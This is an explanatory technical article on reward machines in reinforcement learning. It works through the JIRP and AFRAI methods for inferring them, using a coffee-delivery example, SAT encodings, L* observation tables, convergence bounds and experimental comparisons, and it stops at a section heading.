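# Learning Reward Machines and Task Automata from Experience

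## Reward machines and the problem of learning them

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that sets an artificial agent's reward in tasks where the reward depends on what happened earlier as well as what the agent is doing now. Reward machines come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced them as machines that a designer writes by hand and gives to the agent. Since 2019, several research groups have tried instead to infer the machine from the agent's own episodes or from an expert's behaviour. A reward machine is one kind of task automaton, a broad term for any finite automaton whose states mark the stages of a task.

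### Rewards that depend on the past

An agent in reinforcement learning acts in steps. At each step it observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and receives a number $r$, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, works through the Q-function: $q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The agent keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

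$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the table leads to an optimal policy in the limit.

That guarantee assumes a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. An ordinary learner then settles on always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it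 takes. The obvious fix is to add to the state whether an order is outstanding. Work on doing this efficiently goes back at least to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), but the fix requires someone who already knows which fact is missing.

### Labels, traces and the machine

A reward machine takes events as input, not the raw state of the environment. A proposition is a yes-or-no event that the agent can detect, such as "coffee picked up", and the event vocabulary $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of propositions a machine may refer to. A detector, the labelling function $L$, maps each step $(s,a,s')$ to its label, which is the set of propositions true at that step and may be empty. The trace of an episode is its sequence of labels, together with the rewards received or, for some methods, only the final outcome.

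The machine consists of a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a transition function $\delta_u$ and a reward function $\delta_r$. When it reads label $\ell$ in state $u$, it outputs the reward $\delta_r(u,\ell)$ and moves to state $\delta_u(u,\ell)$. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) call this a simple reward machine in *Reward Machines*. In their general version, each machine state outputs a reward function over $(s,a,s')$, which makes it possible to add, for example, a small penalty on the force a robot applies to its joints. In automata theory, the simple version is a Mealy machine whose outputs are numbers.

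For example, an agent might move around a building laid out as a grid, with a coffee machine on one square and an office on another. The vocabulary has two propositions, $c$ for picking up coffee and $o$ for being at the office. Because the squares are different, $c$ and $o$ never hold at the same step. Episodes have a fixed length. The first delivery of coffee to the office gives a reward of 1, and later deliveries give no reward.

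Three machine states are enough. In $u_0$ the agent has not yet picked up coffee; in $u_1$ it is carrying coffee; in $u_2$ it has delivered the coffee and received the reward. From $u_0$, an arrow marked $c$ leads to $u_1$ and gives reward 0, while $o$ leaves the machine in $u_0$ because visiting the office without coffee achieves nothing. From $u_1$, an arrow marked $o$ leads to $u_2$ and gives reward 1, while another $c$ changes nothing. Every arrow from $u_2$ returns to $u_2$ and gives reward 0. Steps with an empty label never change this machine's state or give a reward, so the traces below omit them. On the trace $c, o, c, o$ the machine runs as follows.

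| Step | Label | State before | Reward | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c$ | $u_0$ | 0 | $u_1$ |
| 2 | $o$ | $u_1$ | 1 | $u_2$ |
| 3 | $c$ | $u_2$ | 0 | $u_2$ |
| 4 | $o$ | $u_2$ | 0 | $u_2$ |

Steps 2 and 4 have the same label, and the agent may have entered the office from the same square with the same move both times. Only one of the two steps is rewarded, so no function of the current position and action can produce these rewards.

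The task is a variant of one from OfficeWorld, a small grid environment used in much of this literature. The 2018 drawing of the coffee reward machine also had a final state that gives no reward, and another state for stepping on a decoration and breaking it. In the later published versions, including the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the episode ends at the first delivery, so no trace contains a second delivery for a learner to learn from.

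Reward machines cannot express every reward. A machine with finitely many states can track loops, sequences and conditions, but it cannot count without limit, so it cannot base rewards on how many times an event has occurred in an endless run. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that when episodes have bounded length, some machine can reproduce any reward that depends on the label history and takes finitely many values. The construction gives each possible trajectory its own chain of states, so the resulting machine is enormous. In episodic tasks, learning a reward machine therefore rests on the assumption that a small machine exists, which is stronger than assuming that some machine does.

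### Pairing the two states

The agent can run the machine alongside the environment and keep track of both states at once. Suppose it knows the pair $(s,u)$ and takes action $a$, which leads to $s'$. The labelling function gives the label, which together with $u$ determines the reward and the next machine state. Earlier history does not affect the reward, so the reward is Markovian over pairs, even though it is non-Markovian over environment states alone, and standard methods such as Q-learning apply again. However, the table is larger. The usual OfficeWorld grid has 12 by 9 squares, so a three-state machine turns 108 positions into 324 pairs. *RM-VLM* (2026), which starts from task descriptions in natural language, relies on the same argument eight years after the first paper.

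Plain Q-learning over pairs wastes information, because each step corrects the entry for one pair only. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm of the 2018 paper, keeps a separate Q-function $q_u$ for every machine state and corrects all of them after every step. For each $u$ in $U$, with $\ell = L(s,a,s')$ and $u' = \delta_u(u,\ell)$:

$$q_u(s,a) \leftarrow q_u(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\delta_r(u,\ell) + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a') - q_u(s,a)\,\big]$$

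Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the agent enters the office without coffee. The machine is in $u_0$, so the step gives no reward and $q_{u_0}$ stays at zero for that move. If the machine had been in $u_1$, the same move would have given a reward of 1 and led to $u_2$, where no more reward is available. QRM therefore raises $q_{u_1}$ for that move from 0 to 0.5, so the agent begins learning how to deliver coffee before it has ever held any.

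This borrowing is sound because the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues show that each correction is equivalent to an ordinary Q-learning update over pairs of environment and machine states, so tabular QRM inherits Q-learning's convergence guarantee. The argument holds only if the agent observes the full state of its environment.

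How much the reuse helps depends on the task. In 2020 Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a close relative of QRM, identical to it when the agent uses tables, on a simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points. With reuse, the robot learned to complete about nine laps in 1,000 steps. Without it, the standard algorithm did no better than random behaviour after 30 million training steps. On a second task, a single run past a chain of markers with a reward only at the end, reuse helped a little and unreliably, since the agent seldom happened to do something that would have been rewarded in another machine state. The extra updates also lengthened an average run on the hardest OfficeWorld task from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) still uses the same multiple update in its own algorithm.

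### When nobody supplies the machine

The 2018 paper starts from the observation that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, thought this unrealistic in many practical situations, because the relations between subtasks often remain implicit and even a reward function that the designer knows can be awkward to write as a machine. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, add that writing machines by hand is laborious and that mistakes can make robots behave in unintended ways.

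In the usual form of the learning problem, the designer still supplies the event vocabulary and the labelling function, and the environment supplies the rewards. The machine's states, transitions and reward outputs are unknown. From traces such as $c, o, c, o$ with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, the learner must find both a good policy and a machine that gives the right rewards on every label sequence the agent can produce.

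Learning a reward machine is difficult because the learner cannot observe the machine's state. Picking up the first coffee gives a reward of 0, the same as an idle step, so the reward at that moment does not indicate that the task has entered a new stage. The evidence comes later, when $o$ gives a reward of 1 after a $c$ and 0 without one. The learner has to introduce a state to account for the difference.

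It can do so only if the vocabulary contains the right events. Without $c$, two episodes of the coffee task can have identical label sequences but different rewards, which no machine of this kind can reproduce. Krug and Neider point out that even a simple Markovian reward for reaching a certain square needs a proposition for that square, and that the designer must provide a suitable labelling function for each environment and task. Most learning methods also assume that the detector makes no errors.

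### Guess, train, refute, guess again

Most of the methods follow the same loop. The learner starts with a hypothesis machine, which may be a single state with a self-loop. The agent trains with this hypothesis, often using QRM, and the learner compares the rewards from the environment with those the hypothesis predicts. A trace on which they differ is a counterexample. The learner stores it and builds a new machine consistent with every stored trace, and then training resumes.

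In the coffee task, a one-state machine that never gives a reward fails at the first delivery, when $c, o$ yields rewards 0, 1. Suppose the learner next tries a two-state machine that rewards every delivery, in which $c$ leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and $o$ leads back to $u_0$ with reward 1. This machine fits both the first delivery and a visit to the office without coffee. But on $c, o, c, o$ it predicts rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, while the environment gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Adding the third state resolves this new counterexample.

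The agent should discover this sort of error quickly, because training on the two-state machine gives it an incentive to fetch a second coffee. A hypothesis that omits a reward is harder to correct, because the agent expects to gain nothing from going where the hypothesis predicts no reward and may get there only through random exploration. A wrong hypothesis also harms learning until it is corrected. The algorithm of Xu, Gavran and colleagues updates the Q-function of the current machine state with the observed reward, but it updates those of the other states with rewards that the hypothesis predicts.

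The methods differ in what triggers a new candidate machine and in how they choose among the many machines that fit the same traces. In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019) check whether the automaton correctly classifies an episode as a success, a dead end or unfinished. Xu and colleagues compare rewards step by step and search for the consistent machine with the fewest states, which is computationally hard in general. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) prefer machines that help predict the next observation, because they use the machine as a memory for an agent that sees only part of its environment.

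### Passive and active learning

A passive learner infers a machine from a fixed set of traces, while an active learner chooses which sequences to test. Given only the trace $c, o$ in the coffee task, a passive learner has to guess the reward for a second delivery, whereas an active one can have the agent produce $c, o, c, o$ and observe the reward. The standard model for active learning is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* asks a teacher whether a given sequence belongs to the target language and whether a proposed automaton is correct.

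Whether learning is passive or active depends on who decides which traces arrive, though the guess-and-refine loop can blur the distinction because it keeps bringing in new traces. In the method of Xu, Gavran and colleagues, the agent encounters counterexamples while pursuing reward, and each new inference uses the traces collected so far. They call this passive. In 2020, Xu, Wu and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, developed the active counterpart, in which the reinforcement learner serves as Angluin's teacher and answers questions by acting in the environment.

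Both kinds appeared within about a year, largely independently. The first version of *Learning Reward Machines* dates from 2019, as do the passive method of Xu, Gavran and colleagues and the subgoal automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. As late as September 2020, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) still claimed to be the first known work to use traditional automata inference for the problem. By then Gaon and Brafman had already tried both a passive algorithm that merges states and an active one based on L* in a single paper. Angluin's teacher can answer a query about any sequence, but an agent in an uncertain environment cannot produce a requested sequence at will. After a set number of failed attempts, their active version recorded the sequence as one that earns no reward.

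## JIRP: the smallest machine consistent with the traces

JIRP (Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies) is the passive method that Xu and colleagues published in 2019. It maintains a hypothesis machine $H$, one Q-function for each state of $H$, and an initially empty set of traces $X$, called the sample. It repeats four steps.

1. Run one episode of QRM with $H$. The agent mostly takes the action that the current machine state's Q-function rates highest, and sometimes a random one. The episode yields a label sequence $\lambda$ and a sequence of observed rewards $\rho$.
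2. Compare $\rho$ with $H(\lambda)$, the rewards that the hypothesis outputs on the same labels. If they agree, return to step 1.
3. If they differ, add the counterexample $(\lambda,\rho)$ to $X$.
4. Replace $H$ with a machine that reproduces every trace in $X$ and has as few states as possible. Reset the Q-functions and return to step 1.

JIRP adds only counterexamples to the sample and discards every trace the hypothesis predicted correctly, so a new hypothesis can contradict an episode the agent has already experienced. In the coffee task, suppose the first hypothesis has one state and always predicts zero reward. The agent enters the office without coffee and receives no reward, as predicted, so JIRP discards the trace. Later the agent happens to deliver coffee, and the trace $(c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1)$ enters the sample. The smallest machine that reproduces this trace has a single state,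 in which $c$ gives reward 0 and $o$ gives reward 1. With that machine the agent learns to go straight to the office, where it receives no reward, and $(o)$ with reward $(0)$ becomes the second counterexample.

### The search for the smallest machine

Finding a minimal consistent machine is NP-complete, so JIRP's basic version uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds true-or-false values for the variables of a propositional formula that satisfy it or establishes that there are none. For $k = 1, 2, \dots$, JIRP builds a formula $\varphi_k^X$ that is satisfiable exactly when some machine with $k$ states reproduces the whole sample. The first $k$ whose formula is satisfiable is the minimum number of states, and the solver's values define the machine.

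The 2019 paper gives these properties of the formula but not the formula itself. Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, a paper by five of JIRP's seven authors and one newcomer, define variables for the machine's transitions and rewards. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, print the constraints in full. There are three kinds of variable:

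| Variable | True when |
|---|---|
| $d_{p,\ell,q}$ | label $\ell$ leads from state $p$ to state $q$ |
| $o_{p,\ell,r}$ | label $\ell$ in state $p$ gives reward $r$ |
| $x_{\lambda,q}$ | the machine is in state $q$ after reading $\lambda$ |

Here $p$ and $q$ range over the $k$ states, $\ell$ over all labels, and $r$ over the rewards that occur in the sample. The sequence $\lambda$ ranges over the prefixes of the stored traces, including the empty prefix $\varepsilon$.

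The first constraints make the machine deterministic: for each state and label, exactly one $d$ variable and exactly one $o$ variable must be true. The next fix the starting point, so that $x_{\varepsilon,u_0}$ is true and $x_{\varepsilon,p}$ is false for every other state. The rest make the machine follow the traces. For every prefix that ends in label $\ell$ with reward $r$, and whose earlier part is $\lambda$, they require

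$$x_{\lambda,p} \wedge d_{p,\ell,q} \rightarrow x_{\lambda\ell,q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\lambda,p} \rightarrow o_{p,\ell,r}$$

for all states $p$ and $q$. In words, if the machine is in $p$ and the arrow for $\ell$ leads to $q$, then it is in $q$ one step later, and the reward on that arrow must be the one the agent observed.

The two coffee traces are $(c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1)$ and $(o)$ with reward $(0)$. With $k=1$, every transition returns to $u_0$, so the machine is in $u_0$ both at the start and after $c$. The first trace then requires $o_{u_0,o,1}$ and the second requires $o_{u_0,o,0}$. A deterministic machine cannot satisfy both, so $\varphi_1^X$ has no solution.

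With $k=2$, the solver can make $d_{u_0,c,u_1}$ true, so that the machine is in $u_1$ after $c$. The traces now require $o_{u_0,c,0}$, $o_{u_1,o,1}$ and $o_{u_0,o,0}$, which do not conflict because they concern three different arrows. Every solution must send $c$ from $u_0$ to $u_1$, since otherwise the contradiction from $k=1$ returns. The traces do not determine some other arrows, such as the one for a second $c$ from $u_1$, and the solver fills these in arbitrarily.

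Some of the resulting machines are odd. Suppose the agent next receives no reward for a second delivery, so $(c,o,c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1,0,0)$ joins the sample. The correct machine has three states, but two are still enough to reproduce all three traces. Let $o$ in $u_1$ give reward 1 and stay in $u_1$, and let $c$ in $u_1$ give reward 0 and lead back to $u_0$. This machine reproduces the new trace, but it also implies that picking up a second coffee cancels the first, and that every return to the office after a delivery is rewarded again. An agent trained on it will soon try such a return and produce $(c,o,o)$ with rewards $(0,1,0)$. Together with $(o)$ with reward $(0)$ and $(c,o,c,o)$ with rewards $(0,1,0,0)$, that trace rules out all two-state machines, and the search moves on to $k=3$.

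Real traces also include steps with empty labels, and the solver has to infer that these steps change nothing. For three states, two propositions (four labels) and two rewards, the formula needs 36 variables for transitions and 24 for rewards, but a single trace of 1,000 steps can add 3,000 variables to track which state the machine is in at each step. Each further proposition doubles the number of labels. Xu and colleagues concede that the approach does not scale to large problems, even with modern solvers.

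If the vocabulary lacks an event that the rewards depend on, such as $c$, the search may fail for every $k$. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) uses JIRP's search with an agent that has an uncertain estimate of its labelling function, and describes a related failure. When no machine encodes the rewards under the current estimate, the inference can produce ever larger machines, which takes a great deal of computation.

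### The convergence theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity, provided that episodes are long enough. If $|M|$ is the number of states in the environment and $|A|$ the number of states in the true machine, the required length is

$$\text{episode length} \;\ge\; 2^{|M|+1}\,(|A|+1) - 1.$$

The convergence proof depends on minimality. The true machine reproduces every sample, because the traces come from the environment itself, so the smallest consistent machine never has more than $|A|$ states. A larger sample can only rule machines out, so the hypotheses never shrink. They also never repeat, since each new one reproduces every counterexample that ruled out an earlier one. With a finite set of rewards there are only finitely many machines of size $|A|$ or less, so JIRP eventually stops changing its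 hypothesis. Without the minimality requirement, a learner could answer every sample with a bigger machine that memorises the traces and predicts nothing new.

The proof then shows that the last hypothesis gives the correct rewards on every attainable label sequence, meaning one that some behaviour can produce in the environment. The agent's random actions give each attainable sequence that fits into an episode a positive probability, so the agent eventually encounters all of them. If the last hypothesis gave a wrong reward on one, the agent would find a counterexample and replace the hypothesis, so it would not have been the last. Since the machine is correct on all attainable sequences, QRM's convergence guarantee applies to the policy.

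The argument works only if at least one disagreement fits within an episode, and this requirement leads to the exponential in the bound. The same labels can leave the agent in any of several positions, so a deterministic automaton that recognises attainable sequences must track the set of possible positions. There are up to $2^{|M|}$ such sets. Combining them with a reward machine, plus one extra state for wrong rewards, gives at most $2^{|M|}(|A|+1)$ states. By a textbook theorem, two deterministic automata that accept different sequences disagree on some sequence whose length is at most the sum of their sizes minus one. Applying this to the hypothesis and the true machine gives the bound.

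The number is enormous even for small grids. The two bounds below apply to a true machine with three states, as in the coffee task. The second bound comes from later work by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues.

| Grid | $\lvert M\rvert$ | 2019 bound on episode length | Later bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 4,095 | 144 |
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 524,287 | 256 |
| 9 by 12 (OfficeWorld) | 108 | about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ | 1,728 |

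Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, who add advice from a language model to JIRP, track a single possible position together with the states of both machines, instead of a set of positions. A shortest path to a disagreement never repeats such a combination. Apart from a term for the advice, their bound is $|M|(|A|+1)^2$. The exponential in the earlier bound therefore came from the proof technique and is a poor guide to how long episodes have to be. Neither bound limits the number of episodes, which determines whether the method is practical.

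### Faster inference by merging states

For practical use, Xu and colleagues replace the SAT solver with RPNI-RM, an adaptation of Regular Positive Negative Inference (RPNI), an algorithm for learning regular languages that José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. RPNI-RM first turns the sample into a prefix tree, a machine with one state for each distinct prefix of the stored traces. For the two coffee traces, the tree has four states: the root, one for $c$, one for $c,o$ and one for $o$. The tree reproduces the sample exactly, and its output on any other sequence is undefined.

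The algorithm then tries to merge pairs of states. If a merge leaves a state with two arrows for the same label, the algorithm also merges the states they lead to. If the merged machine no longer reproduces the sample, the algorithm undoes the merge and tries another pair. In the coffee tree, merging the state for $c$ with the root fails because $o$ would have to give a reward of both 1 and 0. The states for $o$ and $c,o$ both merge with the root successfully. This leaves a two-state machine that gives a reward for every delivery.

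One arrow is still missing because neither trace contains a second $c$ while the agent carries coffee. RPNI-RM sends all missing arrows to an extra sink state with a fixed, arbitrary output. If that output is 0, the machine predicts that picking up coffee twice loses the reward, until an episode with $c,c,o$ shows that it doesn't.

RPNI-RM runs in time polynomial in the number of symbols in the sample, and the machine it returns always reproduces the sample. But it never undoes a merge, and an early merge can block better ones later, so the machine need not be the smallest consistent one. The proof of convergence relies on the machine being minimal, so it doesn't hold here. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that in practice the policies usually still converged to optimal ones.

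Two further changes to JIRP keep the guarantee, the first of which is batching. Inferring a new machine after every counterexample takes a lot of computation, so JIRP collects counterexamples for $N$ episodes and then infers one machine from the enlarged sample. As a result, the agent may train for up to $N$ episodes on a hypothesis already known to be wrong.

The second improvement is to carry over Q-functions, whereas the basic version discards them all whenever the machine changes. A state in the old machine is equivalent to a state in the new one if the two machines, started from those states, give the same rewards on every label sequence. Equivalent states have the same optimal Q-function, so JIRP copies the old estimates to the new state. In the coffee task, an old hypothesis might have a sink state that gives no reward. If the next hypothesis is the correct three-state machine, its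 state after delivery also gives no reward, so JIRP copies the sink's Q-function to it.

Under this rule, a difference on even one sequence prevents the copy. The initial states of the old and new machines are never equivalent, because the new machine reproduces the counterexample and the old one did not. The same is true of each pair of states that the two machines pass through on that trace before their rewards diverge. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned about the parts of the task that the correction does not change, and starts again on the stages leading up to the error.

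### The 2019 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP in three simulated settings, with ten independent runs for each task. In the first, a car had to drive through a residential area to a destination while obeying the rules on right of way. It had to stop for exactly one time unit at every intersection on an ordinary road, but not stop at intersections on a priority road. The car earned a reward of 1 if it reached its destination without a violation, and 0 otherwise. The second setting was OfficeWorld, where the four tasks included delivering coffee and visiting the office, the coffee machine, the office again and the mail room in that order. The third was a 21-by-21 grid modelled on the video game Minecraft, where the agent gathered materials and used them to make a plank, a stick, a bow or a bridge. In the last two settings, the agent slipped sideways in one step out of ten.

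The JIRP paper compared its method with two baselines. One was ordinary Q-learning with one bit of memory per proposition to record whether the event had happened yet. The other was a hierarchical method in which a top-level controller chose the next event to aim for and neural networks chose the moves.

| Setting | Episode length | Batch size $N$ | JIRP optimal within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
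| Driving | 100 steps | 100 | 100,000 steps | near zero after 2,000,000 steps |
| OfficeWorld | 1,000 steps | 30 | 150,000 steps | 60% of optimal after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 steps | 30 | 400,000 steps | 50% of optimal after 600,000 steps |

The OfficeWorld and Minecraft figures are averages over four tasks each. All of these runs used a library implementation of RPNI rather than the SAT solver, so the convergence theorem does not apply to them. Their episodes were also far shorter than the theorem requires. The results are evidence that the heuristic version works on small grids with error-free labels.

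JIRP's advantage over the baselines partly reflects their limited memory. One bit per event cannot represent order, because the same two bits are set whether the agent visited the office before the coffee machine or after it. In the driving task, a bit for stopping at an intersection does not record whether the stop was legal or how long it lasted, so the bits cannot distinguish a lawful journey from one that has already forfeited the reward. The baselines' near-zero result there shows that the task needs a better memory, which JIRP found. Neither baseline had access to the true machine, so the comparison does not measure how much inferring the machine slowed learning.

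In a typical driving run, JIRP's final machine differed from the true one, but the two gave the same rewards on every attainable label sequence. The theorem guarantees only this equivalence. In the coffee task, for example, $c$ and $o$ never hold at the same step, so no episode can show what the machine should do on a label containing both. An arbitrary transition on that label does not affect the policy, though it could if the coffee machine were moved into the office.

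The same thing happens in Krug and Neider's direct successor to JIRP from 2026, which keeps the loop and the search upwards from one state but learns machines that need no labels. Each arrow carries a condition on the raw state, such as $2 \le x < 3$, and an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic, can choose the numbers. On a task with three stops in an office grid, the method learned an optimal policy and a machine with one state fewer than the true one. The missing state came after the final reward, where every episode ended, so no trace could have contained evidence of it. In a version of the office with continuous positions, the solver placed the edges of a one-unit-wide target area up to 0.002 units from their true positions. The agent can land in that gap, so the learned machine was wrong on some attainable trajectories, though the policy still performed well.

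## AFRAI: learning by queries and counterexamples

JIRP learns from the traces the agent happens to produce while pursuing reward. Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference (AFRAI), which Xu and colleagues published in 2020, instead directs the agent to produce particular label sequences. It uses L*, the algorithm from Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), to choose them.

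### Angluin's algorithm

L* learns an automaton from a teacher who knows it and answers two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner names a sequence and the teacher says whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample. In a version for machines with outputs, which suits reward machines, the teacher answers a membership query with the rewards the machine gives along the sequence. Membership queries alone can never identify the automaton's language, because infinitely many languages fit any finite set of answers (University of Warsaw lecture notes).

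The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, a sequence that leads to some state of the machine, and each column stands for a suffix, a continuation to test from there. Each cell holds the reward for the last event when the suffix follows the prefix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix earns a different reward after each. If the rows are identical, the learner assumes for now that both prefixes lead to the same state.

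The upper part of the table holds the prefixes the learner uses to represent states. The lower part holds each of those prefixes extended by one event. The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part, so every transition leads to a known state. It is consistent if any two upper prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows when both are extended by the same event, so no state has two successors for the same event. The learner can build a machine from a closed and consistent table.

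In the coffee task, the upper part contains only the empty prefix at first, and the columns are $c$ and $o$. The empty prefix has the row 0, 0, but the prefix $c$ has the row 0, 1, because going to the office with coffee earns a reward. The table is therefore not closed, so the learner moves $c$ to the upper part and adds its two extensions below.

| Part | Prefix | then $c$ | then $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
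| Upper | empty | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | $o$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | $c, c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | $c, o$ | 0 | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent. The two upper rows give two states, and since the row for $c, o$ equals the row for the empty prefix, the machine returns to its initial state after a delivery. This is the two-state machine that gives a reward for every delivery. The learner needed rewards for ten sequences of at most three events. One of them, $c, o, c$, includes fetching a second coffee after a delivery, but none includes delivering that second coffee.

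The equivalence query then returns the trace $c, o, c, o$ with rewards 0, 1, 0, 0, but the machine predicts a final reward of 1. The learner adds this sequence and all its prefixes to the upper part. The table is now inconsistent. The empty prefix and $c, o$ have the same row, but if each is followed by $c$, a visit to the office then earns 1 for the empty prefix and 0 for $c, o$. To separate them, the learner adds the suffix $c, o$ as a third column.

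| Upper prefix | then $c$ | then $o$ | then $c, o$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee yet |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | carrying coffee |
| $c, o$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | delivered |
| $c, o, c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | delivered |
| $c, o, c, o$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | delivered |

Each of the six rows in the lower part matches one of these, so the repaired table yields the correct three-state machine, and the teacher confirms it.

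Every counterexample forces at least one new state, and the table cannot have more distinct rows than the smallest correct machine has states, so there are fewer wrong proposals than states. The number of membership queries is also modest. For a machine with $n$ states and $|I|$ input events, and counterexamples of length at most $m$, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* cites a bound of order $|I|^2 + |I|mn^2$. JIRP's search for the smallest machine that fits a fixed sample is NP-complete, and L* avoids this search because it can query the traces it needs. Many of these queries are redundant, though. The repaired coffee table covers 28 different sequences, up from 10, and they include $c, o, c, o, o, c, o$, whose last four events add no information.

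### An agent in place of a teacher

In reinforcement learning, there is no teacher who knows the machine, so the agent has to answer the queries by acting. To learn the reward for $c, o, c, o$, it must go to the coffee machine and then the office, twice, without triggering any other event on the way. It may not yet know how to do this, and if the sequence never occurs, it cannot tell whether the sequence is impossible or its attempts were unlucky. Equivalence queries are harder to answer, because no number of episodes that agree with a hypothesis proves it correct. The agent can only keep acting until an episode contradicts the hypothesis.

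AFRAI turns each membership query into a yes-or-no question about labels and rewards together, such as whether the labels $c, o$ give the rewards 0, 1, so its table contains only ones and zeros. The automaton that the table describes accepts exactly the correct pairings of labels and rewards. It needs one more state than the reward machine: a sink for sequences with a wrong reward.

To answer the query, AFRAI builds a query automaton, which is a chain with one link for each event in the sequence. When the next event in the chain occurs, the automaton moves forward one link and gives an artificial reward of 1. Any other event leaves it where it is, without a penalty. The agent trains on these artificial rewards, with a Q-function that it uses only for queries, and records the real rewards. An agent that passes through the office before fetching coffee can therefore still collect both artificial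 rewards for $c, o$, although its trace begins with $o$ and does not answer the query.

If the labels appear with the stated rewards, AFRAI records a 1. If they appear with different rewards, it records a 0. If neither happens within a fixed number of episodes (500 in the experiments), it also records a 0, but this entry is only a guess. If a later trace contains the labels with the stated rewards, AFRAI changes the entry to 1 and checks again whether the table is closed and consistent. Before running new episodes, AFRAI searches its stored traces, since an earlier episode may already contain the answer.

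To answer an equivalence query, the agent trains on the hypothesis machine using a separate Q-function and the real rewards, much as in JIRP, until a trace contradicts the machine.

Xu and colleagues prove that AFRAI almost surely eventually learns a machine that is correct on every attainable label sequence, and that its policy converges to an optimal one. The proof relies on the corrections, because without them a sequence the agent failed to produce in 500 episodes could permanently leave a false zero in the table. The rest follows JIRP's proof and needs the same exponential episode length. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that the same history always earns the same reward.

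### AFRAI's results

The 2020 experiments used OfficeWorld and the 21-by-21 Minecraft grid, with ten runs per task. The agent had to trigger events in a fixed order, which in OfficeWorld were visits to places marked $a$, $b$ and $c$ ($c$ no longer stands for coffee). Xu and colleagues compared AFRAI with the SAT version of JIRP, with the method of *Learning Reward Machines*, which targets partially observed environments, and with PPO2, a neural-network method given the agent's past states as input.

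| Task | Order of events | Steps allowed | AFRAI optimal after | JIRP optimal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | $a, b, a, c$ | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | not reached |
| Office 2 | $b, c, a$, then again | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | not reached |
| Office 3 | $c, b, a, b, c, a$ | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Hammer | string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
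| Spear | string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

The other two baselines did not reach an optimal policy on any task.

The paper's introduction gives AFRAI's advantage as at least 88.8%, but these figures do not support that. On the one task that both methods solved, AFRAI needed about 11% fewer steps than JIRP. The 88.8% looks like 4.0 million divided by 4.5 million, which is the share of JIRP's steps that AFRAI used rather than the share it saved.

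The entries marked "not reached" also depend on where the runs stopped. The spear runs stopped at 250,000 steps, which may have been too few for JIRP, since it took up to 400,000 steps on comparable Minecraft tasks in its 2019 experiments. Those experiments used the faster state-merging version of JIRP, which the 2020 paper did not include. AFRAI learned faster in this comparison, but it is unknown how much faster it is than the best passive learning method.

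### Giving up, or planning with a known environment

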